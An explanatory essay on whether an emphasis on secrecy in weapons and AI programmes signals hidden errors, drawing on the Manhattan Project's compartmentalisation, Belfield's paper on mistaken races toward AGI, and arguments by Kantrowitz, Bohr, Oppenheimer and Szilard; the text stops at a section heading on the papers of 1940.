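# Secrecy as a warning sign in weapons and AI programmes

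## What secrecy means in a weapons or AI programme

Governments that build new weapons and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) both keep part of their work secret. Hardly anyone objects to all of this secrecy, since publishing a bomb design would help people who might misuse it. The dispute is over an emphasis on secrecy, meaning demands for silence that extend beyond technical details to a programme's aims, its risks or disagreements among its staff. Some historians, former insiders and AI policy researchers think experts should treat such an emphasis as a warning that facts or criticism are not reaching decision-makers. Others answer that somebody has to guard dangerous knowledge, and that broad silence around it is a normal drawback of doing so.

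The obvious historical case is the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves of the Army ran it from September 1942, and he and his staff developed many of the methods that later secret programmes adopted.

### Kinds of secret

A programme can hide its existence, how its technology works, what the technology is for, what might go wrong with it, or its own people's disagreements about these things. Keeping one of these secret does not always require keeping the others secret. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, a history of the bomb project. According to OSTI, the scientific information office of the US Department of Energy, General Leslie Groves, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and others personally reviewed the text to make sure it contained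 nothing useful to a bomb-maker. The public still learned that the project existed, where its plants were and what physics lay behind the weapon.

Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had wanted a similar division a month earlier. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces a July 1945 letter in which Teller explained why he did not feel it was his place to object to the military's use of the bomb, but felt entitled to ask for an end to secrecy "at least as far as the broad issues of our work are concerned".

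The division is not always clean. The existence of a large programme is itself a technical hint, because a rival learns from it that competent people expect the technology to work. Large programmes are also hard to hide. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing and concluded from this alone that a bomb programme was under way. Early in 1945 a group of visiting Indian scientists alarmed the Manhattan Project's security staff by asking to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. The visitors said that they had deduced its purpose, as any technical person might.

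Secrecy also varies in whom it excludes, which may be a rival state or company, the general public, the legislature, or colleagues in the next building. In Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *General Groves Meets the Press* (2012), Wellerstein describes an idea for a table of who knew about the bomb during the war and gives a few of the entries. Joseph Stalin knew, but Vice President Harry Truman, most workers at the two big production sites, and most members of Congress did not. A secret can therefore fail against a foreign power and still hold against the legislature that pays for the work, so asking only whether it was kept does not settle much.

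### The tools

A government classifies information by legally marking it as secret, with penalties for disclosure. Most American classification is based on presidential orders, but nuclear information has its own statute. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information, and only its 1954 successor has done so since. Congress used the 1946 Act to extend the Manhattan Project's wartime controls into peacetime.

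A clearance is official permission to see classified information, and officials can withdraw it. Wartime managers used clearances both to keep unreliable people out and to control the people they let in. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the main scientists working on fission, because he had signed some petitions that it thought too radical. Vannevar Bush, who then headed the government's scientific research office, overrode the refusal. According to Wellerstein's summary, Bush replied that scientists who might be security risks perhaps ought to be brought inside, under a secrecy oath and observation, where they would find it harder to spread what they knew. He thought that if the work came close to practical results, it might be wise to do this with "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject.

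Clearance also depended on how useful a person was. In June 1943 an Army security officer reported that Oppenheimer, then director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, might still have Communist connections. Groves ordered him cleared the next month anyway, because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project". Oppenheimer lost his clearance after a security hearing in 1954, which effectively ended his career in government.

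Compartmentalisation means dividing a project so that each person, even one with a clearance, learns only what their own task requires. The US government later built this into special access programmes, which are classified programmes with tighter limits on who may know of them than an ordinary clearance gives. A Top Secret clearance is not enough to gain access, because an official has to approve each person for that particular programme. In some cases the government will not acknowledge that the programme exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* describes the Manhattan Project as the template for Cold War secret programmes, with its compartments, cover stories, minimal notice to Congress and "black" budgets, meaning money that officials hide from ordinary view.

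Companies protect secrets by milder means. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue someone who takes it, and US law makes some thefts a crime. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which an employee, investor or partner promises not to reveal what they learn. Internal silos are the corporate form of compartmentalisation, in which managers open code, documents and discussion channels only to the teams that need them.

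### How the Manhattan Project kept its secrets

Scientists were the first to propose secrecy about the bomb. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US account, refugee physicists tried in 1939 to persuade their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission. The Americans declined at first, but by April 1940, with war in Europe, a National Research Council committee was getting most of them to withhold sensitive papers.

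In March 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the Army to build the bomb and asked for "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein writes that over the following years officials came to read that phrase as an order to hide even the existence of the secret. Roosevelt did little to discourage them. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* says the work had to be "even more drastically guarded than other highly secret war developments".

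Groves had to apply this to a workforce the size of a city. In *Groves interview Fred Freed* (1963), the transcript of a filmed interview, he said that more than 600,000 people passed through the project and that employment peaked close to 150,000. The usual figure for the peak is lower, about 125,000 to 130,000. His principle was that each person should know everything the job required and nothing else. District regulations told managers to organise employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. The Army pushed the idea well beyond the laboratories:

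- Engineers broke up plant blueprints so that no single holder could see what the whole was for.
- Purchasing staff required that suppliers not make and assemble a piece of equipment at the same location.
- Plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers.
- Security staff gave code names to sites, materials and people. Plutonium became "94" and Arthur Compton became "A. H. Comas".

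Most workers did not know exactly what their building produced. At the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, which separated uranium for the bomb, officials also gave employees a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product.

Daily life followed the same pattern. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes FBI background checks that could take weeks, signed pledges of silence and badges whose colour showed how much the wearer could know. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue. Senior scientists wore white and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Censors read all mail entering or leaving Los Alamos, and they questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about the coded puzzles he sent his wife. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Groves's biographer recalls in the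 National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert S. Norris's Interview (2002)* that Groves also forbade diaries and made Crawford Greenewalt of the chemical company DuPont stop keeping one. Groves himself kept few written records, which he called "just a security hazard" in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*. Keeping few records protected the project from spies, but it also left less evidence for anyone who later wanted to check a decision.

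Manhattan Project staff monitored about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. In June 1943 the federal Office of Censorship asked every editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of substances that included uranium and hafnium. Leslie Groves, the project's director, had resisted the plan because he feared it would do more harm than good. The censors also persuaded him to allow some local news near the Tennessee and Washington State plants, because a total blackout would have drawn more attention than a few dull stories about land purchases.

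The Manhattan Project's money came from general War Department accounts. For the first years hardly anyone in Congress knew what it was spent on, and from 1944 a few congressional leaders did. In an interview held by Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history archive, Groves recalled that these leaders told the other members, "don't ask any questions".

### Why Los Alamos was less divided

Compartmentalisation drew more complaints than any other part of the system, most of them from scientists. The physicist Edward Condon spent a month at Los Alamos before deciding he would be more useful at his old employer. He wrote that the policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb effort, told a committee of Congress after the war that the project could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if the people holding two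 related facts had been able to compare them. Szilard was the policy's most vocal critic, and his estimate, made in hindsight, can't be verified. The physicist James Franck also disliked the system, but conceded in September 1945 that the Army officers had to be unrelenting. He still thought it had wasted talent and time. Groves believed that limiting what people knew made them "stick to their knitting" and work more efficiently.

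Los Alamos got a partial exemption because designing a bomb nobody had built required theorists, chemists and explosives specialists to catch one another's mistakes, whereas a machine operator could run a console without knowing what it was for. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists with white badges could discuss the project's progress and main difficulties. Wellerstein reads Oppenheimer's June 1943 memo on the circulation of information as an attempt to compromise between the full exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's need-to-know rule.

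Groves tolerated freer exchange within Los Alamos because the site was isolated. The Army thought universities were too open to leaks, so it had put the laboratory in the desert, with guards and censors. Exchange with other sites remained tightly restricted. That same June, Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed rules for sharing information with the Chicago laboratory that worked on plutonium production. Only named individuals could exchange information, and only if it would help both laboratories. They could not discuss production reactors, weapons or time schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Within weeks, Teller and Oppenheimer both worried that the rules were too restrictive. The freer exchange within Los Alamos also carried a risk, since Soviet intelligence had sources there.

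### What Groves said secrecy was for

Groves told Freed in 1963 that he had wanted to keep the work secret from Germany and Japan, and almost from the start from Russia too, which in practice meant keeping it from every other nation. The "major purpose", he said, was complete military surprise when the bomb fell. The official account gives similar reasons and adds that officials feared sabotage and did not want to spur Germany to speed up its own work. Although almost no Americans knew about the project, Groves also held on principle that he had no right to give away something that belonged to them, since their government was paying for it.

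These purposes all concerned foreign countries, but the rule also applied at home. Compartmentalisation applied, in Groves's words, "to everyone, including members of the Executive Department, military personnel and members of Congress". Rank or office alone did not give anyone access. Roosevelt would not even tell the State Department about the project.

Excluding officials may have been a by-product of preventing leaks, since every extra person who knows a secret may talk. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, supposed that this was why Roosevelt had left his department out. Wellerstein argues that the exclusion was more deliberate, and that the project's leaders feared Congress itself. Congress could cut the money or force a public debate, whereas German knowledge of the bomb probably could not stop it. Groves's actions and words give this argument some support. In April 1945 he and the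 secretary of war, Henry Stimson, toured the Tennessee site to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen". When Freed asked why the United States had not first staged a harmless demonstration of the bomb, Groves mentioned the loss of surprise and the months of work, but also that there would have been "a terrific argument in this country". He did not tell Freed that keeping Congress and other officials out was a purpose of the secrecy, but it was part of his rule, and he plainly saw its use.

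### From state secrets to company secrets

An AI developer can use many of the same secrecy measures as a weapons programme, such as need-to-know access, code names, restricted rooms and promises of silence, but without the same legal force. A government can prosecute people who disclose classified information. A company relies mainly on contracts, backed by trade-secret law, so the usual penalty is a lawsuit or the loss of a job or money. Courts are also reluctant to enforce a promise to conceal a crime, and since 2016 US law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. These protections are less useful when a technology is dangerous but no one has broken a law.

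The two regimes are more alike in daily practice than their legal bases suggest. The Manhattan Project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information. According to the official history, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, these usually ended in a reprimand, a reminder of the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again. The same history attributed the system's success largely to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. Companies also rely on loyalty, though of a different kind. A firm that takes on classified government work, as DuPont did, is subject to both regimes.

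Other differences make an AI company harder for outsiders to scrutinise. It has products to sell and investors to attract, so it can rarely hide that it exists, but it can hide a particular model, a worrying test result or a row among its staff. It also has no equivalent of the appropriations vote. Groves's superiors briefed congressional leaders in 1944 because they needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year and could no longer find it quietly. A private developer that needs more money goes to investors, and it need not tell a legislature anything unless a law requires it to.

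State secrets also tend to become public eventually. In November 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists was already writing rules for releasing the wartime research, and the government has since declassified all thirty-six volumes of the project's official history. No such process applies to a company's internal papers, so outsiders rely heavily on court filings and on people who leave and talk to learn about an AI developer's private decisions.

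## The case for treating an emphasis on secrecy as a warning sign

Physicists who had done secret weapons work made most of the older arguments for this view. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, made a recent version of the case in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), written partly for machine-learning researchers who may not know much history. The paper looks back at two American crash programmes. The United States started its atomic bomb programme because it feared a German bomb, and in the late 1950s it rushed to build long-range missiles because officials believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Belfield thinks both were mistaken races, in which supporters pointed to a rival's effort that did not exist or was much smaller than they believed.

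He worries that able and well-meaning people will make the same mistake about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as human experts at nearly all cognitive work. He thinks the most likely version is an American project that starts from fear of a Chinese one. If that project took the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, 0.4%, it would have cost about $84 billion a year when he wrote.

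Belfield draws three lessons. Experts should make sure a race is really happening, be careful when someone emphasises secrecy, and not give up their own power too easily. The lessons depend on one another. Evidence about a rival's programme is usually secret, so an expert who hears that the country is falling behind often has to take it on trust. But a sprint needs experts to argue for it and to do the work, so they are in a good position to ask for the evidence first. When a reader asked what keeping this power would look like in practice, Belfield answered that scientists need not start campaigning for a programme just because it looks inevitable, and that they can leave, or threaten to leave, if the race turns out to be imaginary.

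Belfield argues that secrecy preserved the false beliefs about Germany and the Soviet Union. For example, the 1961 intelligence estimate that disproved the missile gap was classified above Top Secret. He also argues that secrecy sidelined people who had doubts about racing, as when Secretary of State James Byrnes stopped a petition by Leo Szilard from reaching President Truman. He adds that the fear of losing a clearance makes people conform and, citing the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, that access to secrets has a certain glamour.

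Belfield accepts that some secrecy is justified, for instance to keep dangerous knowledge from opponents, and he approves of AI developers who check a model for possible misuse before they release it in full. One reader asked whether his advice also applied to AI safety groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warned of great danger while keeping much of its own research private. He replied that his advice was "be careful about secrecy" rather than "don't be secret". He is most wary of secret sprints, of people who announce a race but won't show the evidence, and of pressure to join a secret project. The reader's question was fair, though, because a private finding that AI is about to become dangerous can justify a rush as easily as a private finding about China, and outsiders have just as much reason to check it.

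### How much the sign is worth

One objection from readers was that the essay relies on hindsight. In 1940 a Nazi atomic bomb was a real possibility, and a government that waited for proof might have learned the truth too late. Belfield agrees that the early decisions were defensible, but he finds it striking that accurate information did not stop either build-up when it arrived in 1944 and 1961.

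The other objection was that Belfield had chosen two cases in which the fear was wrong. He mentions opposite errors, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb, but his lessons do not draw on them. He conceded that critics could accuse him of selecting cases by their outcome. He said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale and had not tried to establish how often such mistakes happen.

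A study of programmes that went wrong can show how many of them were secretive. But if programmes that went well were equally secretive, an expert cannot use secrecy to tell which kind they have joined. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of troubled programmes that show a sign divided by the share of sound programmes that show it. A ratio of 1 means the sign is useless, and the further the ratio rises above 1, the more the sign should worry an observer.

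An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of warning sign matters. Suppose 20 of 100 high-stakes programmes are badly misjudged and the other 80 are sound.

| Sign | Misjudged programmes that show it | Sound programmes that show it | Chance that a programme with the sign is misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses secrecy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 82, about 22% |
| Hides risks from its own overseers | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 20, or 60% |

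An expert who knows only that a programme is one of these 100 should put the chance that it is misjudged at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Learning that the programme stresses secrecy raises the chance to about 22%, because the likelihood ratio is only 1.125, and that is hardly a reason to act. Learning that it hides risks from its own overseers raises the chance to 60%, because the likelihood ratio is 6, and multiplying the starting odds by 6 gives 6 to 4.

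The 60% figure depends heavily on how often sound programmes hide risks from their overseers. If 30% of them did so, instead of 10%, the figure would drop to 33%. Belfield doesn't estimate these rates, and two cases are too few to work them out. Someone would also have to decide in advance what "misjudged" means. The Manhattan Project succeeded as engineering because it produced a working bomb, but on Belfield's account the German programme that justified it did not exist.

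Hidden risks are also hard for outsiders to detect. A staff member who knows that a bad test result never reached the people who should have had it has strong evidence of a problem, but the fact that an outsider has heard of no such case is only weak evidence that there are none.

So Belfield's lesson is most plausible if it is about who lacks the facts, rather than how heavily a programme is guarded. It still needs a reason to expect worse decisions from programmes that keep facts from critics and overseers, and the older writers give several.

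### Kantrowitz on errors that powerful people cherish

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz knew defence work well. In the 1950s he used shock tubes, a type of cannon that produces brief bursts of very fast, hot gas, to work out how missile warheads could re-enter the atmosphere without burning up. His laboratory later built powerful lasers that became part of the basis for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Reason's profile *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness* says he traced his interest in openness to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

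Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, argued that in a long peacetime rivalry a democracy gains more strength from openness than its adversaries do. By openness he meant public access to the information needed for public decisions, which is much narrower than publishing everything. He did not object to secret submarine positions or to surprise in war. He also warned that research workers like himself have a bias towards openness, because publishing earns them rewards. He thought people inside secret programmes have the opposite bias, because access to deeper secrets gives them status.

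His argument begins with the philosopher Karl Popper's description of scientific progress as trial and the elimination of error. Trial requires people to listen to unexpected ideas. Hierarchies are bad at this, and an inventor usually gets a hearing by first winning support outside the hierarchy. Secrecy makes that much harder, whether the inventor works inside or outside the project.

Kantrowitz distinguished two kinds of error when discussing how errors are eliminated. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone powerful. A cherished error is one that powerful people want to keep because their prestige, political position or money depends on it. Removing one always involves a fight, which in open science takes place in meetings and journals, where others can examine the evidence. In a secret project the fight becomes political and the stronger side wins, although both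 sides will probably go on using scientific language.

Kantrowitz explained this by the pressures on project leaders. A large government project needs allies to keep its funding. A choice that looks technical may decide whether money goes to Ohio or Texas, and admitting a weakness may cost the project part of its budget. The leaders of an open project have the same temptations, but they face criticism from outside scientists who don't depend on the project. When the technical facts are secret, those scientists can't make informed criticisms, and an insider who spots a fault can't ask them for help. Secrecy also harms public debate. Kantrowitz gave the example of whether an enemy could defeat SDI with decoy warheads. Because the work on countermeasures was secret, the public heard opposing authorities interpret information that neither side could show.

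He expected secrecy to do the most damage when a programme attempts a big advance. A small improvement needs little new knowledge, so planners can foresee most of it. An ambitious one will involve serious mistakes, and progress depends on how quickly people find them.

Secrecy also shelters waste and misconduct, according to Kantrowitz. Reagan's 1982 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Kantrowitz read the list as a summary of what officials actually use secrecy for. He thought the ban was nearly useless because it left inefficient officials with the means to conceal their inefficiency.

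The most disputed part of the essay is Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy systems decay. He argued that officials learn from watching one another that they can abuse secrecy and get away with it. As more of them do it, the rules become harder to enforce and the abuse spreads faster. This takes time, so a new organisation that recruits people from open institutions during an emergency may keep their standards for a while. Kantrowitz used this to explain why secrecy seemed to serve the United States well in the Second World War. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old and corrupted secrecy system.

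Kantrowitz expected new wartime organisations full of university scientists to cope with secrecy, but the Manhattan Project was one of these, and it is Belfield's leading example of a programme that secrecy led astray. Both could be right, because they are talking about different mistakes. The weekly colloquia at Los Alamos helped scientists catch errors in the design of the bomb, but were much less useful for checking whether Germany was building one.

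### What Kantrowitz proposed, and his evidence

Kantrowitz wanted the government to pay for small unclassified research programmes alongside its secret ones, with no connection between the two. For SDI, outside scientists would study the basic physics of decoys and of telling them apart from warheads, while decoy designs stayed secret. Critics could then prove their claims about countermeasures if they were right, and the case for SDI would be stronger if they were wrong.

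Kantrowitz's best evidence came from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians around the world because he feared it would show other countries that their codes were insecure, or produce codes that even the NSA could not break. Inman evidently expected foreign secret agencies to miss things that a few open researchers would find, and Kantrowitz saw no reason why an American secret agency would be different. The argument is clever but has a gap, because if the NSA already knew that foreign codes were weak, at least one secret agency was finding such things by itself.

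He had also got opponents to argue about technical facts in public. In May 1985 four scientists, including the prominent SDI critic Richard Garwin, took part in a public proceeding at Dartmouth College on the programme's technical basis. They agreed on a great deal and narrowed their remaining disputes to specific questions. The result suggests that open cross-examination can help with a politically charged subject, though it does not show how the same four people would have done in private.

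Pentagon advisers had come to similar views two decades earlier. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, a Defense Science Board panel under the physicist Frederick Seitz thought that the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, even if it acted alone. The panel called this impractical for the time being, but suggested that the government could usefully cut classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. In its report, the panel advised that secrecy is most worthwhile close to design and production, for example for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and less so for research. Support for Kantrowitz's position was therefore not limited to academics who wanted to publish.

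Kantrowitz's broadest argument is his weakest. He argued that open societies have survived and been imitated because openness makes them strong, and noted that technology advanced fastest in Western Europe and America during the industrial revolution. But those countries differed from others in many ways besides openness. He seems to have known that the argument needed more work, because he told Reason that he would like to know the history of secrecy better so he could make a better case.

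### The dispute over decay

A sympathetic reviewer of *The Weapon of Openness* complained that it has few concrete examples and even fewer sources. Gregory Lewis, whose field is biosecurity, went further in a written exchange with the reviewer. He thought that listing considerations for or against secrecy tells us little about how much of it to have. He compared the problem to psychiatric detention. It is easy to see how locking people up for their own good might go terribly wrong, and it sometimes has, but this does not settle what the law should be.

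Lewis accepted that secrecy does harm, including worse reasoning and more corruption, but he doubted that the harm keeps growing. The NSA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and many defence contractors have done secret technical work for decades, and Lewis saw no sign that these organisations were dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. He admitted that the comparison is hard to interpret, since larger budgets could have hidden a decline, or the organisations might have done even better with more openness. But he thought it was up to Kantrowitz's side to separate the effect of long secrecy from everything else.

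If secrecy does a roughly constant amount of harm, a government can keep a programme closed for as long as the benefits outweigh that harm. But if the harm grows without limit, it will eventually be better to open up any secret programme, and the people running it may be the last to notice.

The reviewer answered that secret organisations have the motive and the means to hide their failures, so there is probably more waste than outsiders can see. That is reasonable, but it can't prove that secret organisations get worse with time. Someone who treats a good record as evidence of concealment will never find a record that counts against Kantrowitz's theory. The reviewer also suggested a fairer test. The Manhattan Project was new and brief, so its success fits the theory, and a critic would need to find major successes by institutions that had been secret for a long time.

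Lewis had already offered a possible example, saying that the NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking codes, years before it appeared in the open literature. Another participant replied that IBM had developed the method and then given it to the NSA, which would make it poor evidence for what a closed agency can do by itself. The participants also disagreed about how far ahead of public research the NSA was. One put the lead at about 30 years, which another thought impossible. It is not surprising that nobody in the exchange could measure decay, given how much informed outsiders disagreed about the lead itself.

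Companies are another difficulty for Kantrowitz's argument, because they routinely develop products in secret and many do it well. The reviewer suggested that companies might quickly lose business to competitors when they make bad decisions, that other firms might replace those that decay, or that company secrets might not last as long. These explanations are only partly reassuring about AI developers, because customers will leave a company whose product doesn't work but can't react to a risk they have never heard of.

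Secrecy can also sometimes improve judgement. One participant pointed out that people in a confidential cabinet meeting may say what they really think, because nobody will quote it against them later. This helps explain why hiding risks from one's own overseers is a better warning sign than holding private discussions. A cabinet can argue in private and still give the legislature an honest account of the risks.

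On the whole, Lewis has the stronger argument on this narrow point, because Kantrowitz asserted steady decay without demonstrating it. But the case for treating secrecy as a warning sign does not depend on steady decay. If closed programmes are worse at removing cherished errors from the start, an expert has reason to be careful even in a programme's first year.

### Bohr's open world

Kantrowitz took his title from a remark he attributed to Niels Bohr, to the effect that secrecy is the best weapon of a dictatorship and openness should be the best weapon of a democracy. Teller (1987) words the remark differently in *Secrecy in Science*, so its exact form is uncertain. In his own memoranda, Bohr was less concerned with which side openness would strengthen than with having it on all sides, because he did not think states could otherwise trust one another enough to avoid an arms race.

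Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and British officials told him about the bomb project soon afterwards. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces the memoranda in which he set out his reasoning. In July 1944 he warned President Roosevelt that the advantage of having the bomb first would be temporary, and that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh it. He thought no customary form of control would be enough, because countries could prepare for the competition in secret. To prevent that, they would have to be open about their industry and military preparations as well as their science. No government would agree to this unless it was guaranteed common security in return, so the openness had to be mutual.

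A second memorandum, in March 1945, added that inspection would be manageable because producing the bomb's materials took a special kind of effort. It also warned that if the United States and Britain waited until other countries were well advanced in their own preparations, an offer to negotiate might look like an attempt at coercion.

Bohr took this argument to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in person. Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, describes the meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 as a disaster, in which Bohr was hardly allowed to explain himself. Roosevelt was much warmer on 26 August. But when the two leaders met the following month, they rejected Bohr's approach and ordered enquiries to make sure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. Churchill wrote that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the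 edge of mortal crimes".

In lectures that The New York Review of Books published in 1964, Oppenheimer argued that Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood Bohr and thought they were turning down a proposal to tell the world about the bomb. Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin about future control, with a public explanation only later, if they reached an understanding. He didn't want to abolish privacy, since he thought people needed it to make mistakes and correct them. He wanted openness about anything that might threaten the security of the world.

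The episode is a small example of what Belfield worries about. Bohr came under suspicion mainly because a Russian physicist had written to him, and partly because he had discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge and adviser to Roosevelt who had no formal clearance. According to Oppenheimer, that suspicion ended Bohr's communication with the president, and Bohr never managed to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. The rules against leaks thus hindered an argument about whether the secrecy was wise, and did little to hide the bomb's existence, since Stalin already knew of it.

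Bohr tried again in 1948, proposing to George Marshall, then secretary of state, that the United States offer full mutual openness. He thought the offer would do good even if the Soviet Union refused it, since a refusal would suggest a lack of confidence in its own cause. Marshall did not take up the idea. On 9 June 1950 Bohr made these efforts public in his letter to the United Nations. He wrote that citizens can work together only if they know the general conditions in their country, and that the same holds between nations.

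An early approach might not have worked. Oppenheimer admired Bohr but knew of nothing in Stalin's behavior that gave "any shred of hope on that score", and Bohr acknowledged that openness would require bigger changes from societies that had developed in isolation. His proposal also does little to help an expert judge a particular programme, because it was about relations between states. But it does identify a harm that the managers of a secret programme are badly placed to notice. They can see what a rival might learn from them more easily than what it will assume about a programme it isn't allowed to inspect. The University of Copenhagen's *Open World Conference 2025* (2025) marked the 75th anniversary of Bohr's letter with discussions that included artificial intelligence and the legitimate limits of openness.

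### Oppenheimer on facts too secret to think about

Oppenheimer still held a clearance when he complained, in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), that the important facts about the arms race were known "in secrecy and in fear, only to a few men". He gave two examples of the result. In the first, a former president who had been briefed on Soviet atomic capability publicly doubted all the conclusions that officials had drawn from the evidence. Two former leaders of the wartime bomb project shared his doubts, but they no longer had access to the evidence, so their public advice was wrong. In the second, a senior Air Defense Command officer said that American policy was to protect the country's striking force but not really the country itself, because that would be too big a job. Oppenheimer called such ideas follies and thought they could arise only when even people who know the facts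 have nobody to discuss them with.

Secrecy also discouraged everyone else from thinking about the subject. Oppenheimer wrote that a responsible person will not offer an opinion if he believes that somebody else knows the truth and he doesn't. Outside critics lack information, as Kantrowitz pointed out, but they may also stop trying because they assume that the insiders must have good reasons. If outsiders have stopped criticising a programme, an expert who joins it should not assume that they agree with it.

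Oppenheimer accepted that some important atomic secrets had to be kept. He wanted the government to publish the characteristics and probable effects of American weapons, their rough numbers, the changes likely over the next few years, and its general estimate of Soviet strength. He did not think this would help the Soviet Union, which could work most of it out from published material and had other sources. As a first step, officials should release what the enemy must already know. But what the enemy knows is often secret too, so the public would still depend on officials to apply the rule honestly.

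## The case for secrecy, and how well it kept knowledge from rivals

One argument for secrecy around a dangerous technology is that scientists can always publish a withheld result later, but nobody can withdraw a published one. Even a small chance that a result would help a hostile government build a weapon may outweigh a year or two of slower science. Even if the secret eventually gets out, the delay can be valuable, because a war may end in the meantime or the leading country may find a defence. Kantrowitz could be right that closed programmes protect errors, and a government might still sensibly accept those errors to keep a bomb from its enemies.

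This argument only works if secrecy delays rivals. The atomic bomb is a good test case because five major powers tried to build one during the Second World War, and historians now know a good deal about what each learned and when.

### Szilard's campaign to stop publication

In 1933 Leo Szilard realised that if one neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two more, a chain reaction might spread through a lump of material. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs from letters and interviews how Szilard tried to keep the idea from spreading. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues thought the reaction wouldn't work, and some suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent on it.

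The discovery of nuclear fission, announced in January 1939, made a nuclear chain reaction much more plausible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that caution meant playing it down, while Szilard thought caution meant assuming it would happen and preparing for it.

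Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi disliked holding papers back, but he accepted the majority's wish, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers.

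On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris a proposal that addressed the main practical objection, the loss of credit. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date each arrived but not print it, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival American group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but went along with the plan.

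The French refused to join the pact. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would honour an agreement promoted, as far as they knew, only by two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. They might also lose funding to develop nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb, if others published first. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French result, so the secret seemed to be out. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, blames a letter in the *Physical Review* instead. On either account, a misunderstanding about what had already been published helped to defeat the plan.

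On 22 April 1939 the French team published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, two groups of scientists wrote to ministries, and the army soon had a secret nuclear project. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort to stop such results being published came very close to succeeding and then failed disastrously.

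Even if the physicists in Paris had stayed silent, the secret might not have lasted long. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that once Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer knew about fission, they each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. The pact could have hidden a measurement, but the idea of a chain reaction was by then fairly obvious to a good nuclear physicist.

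### The papers of 1940

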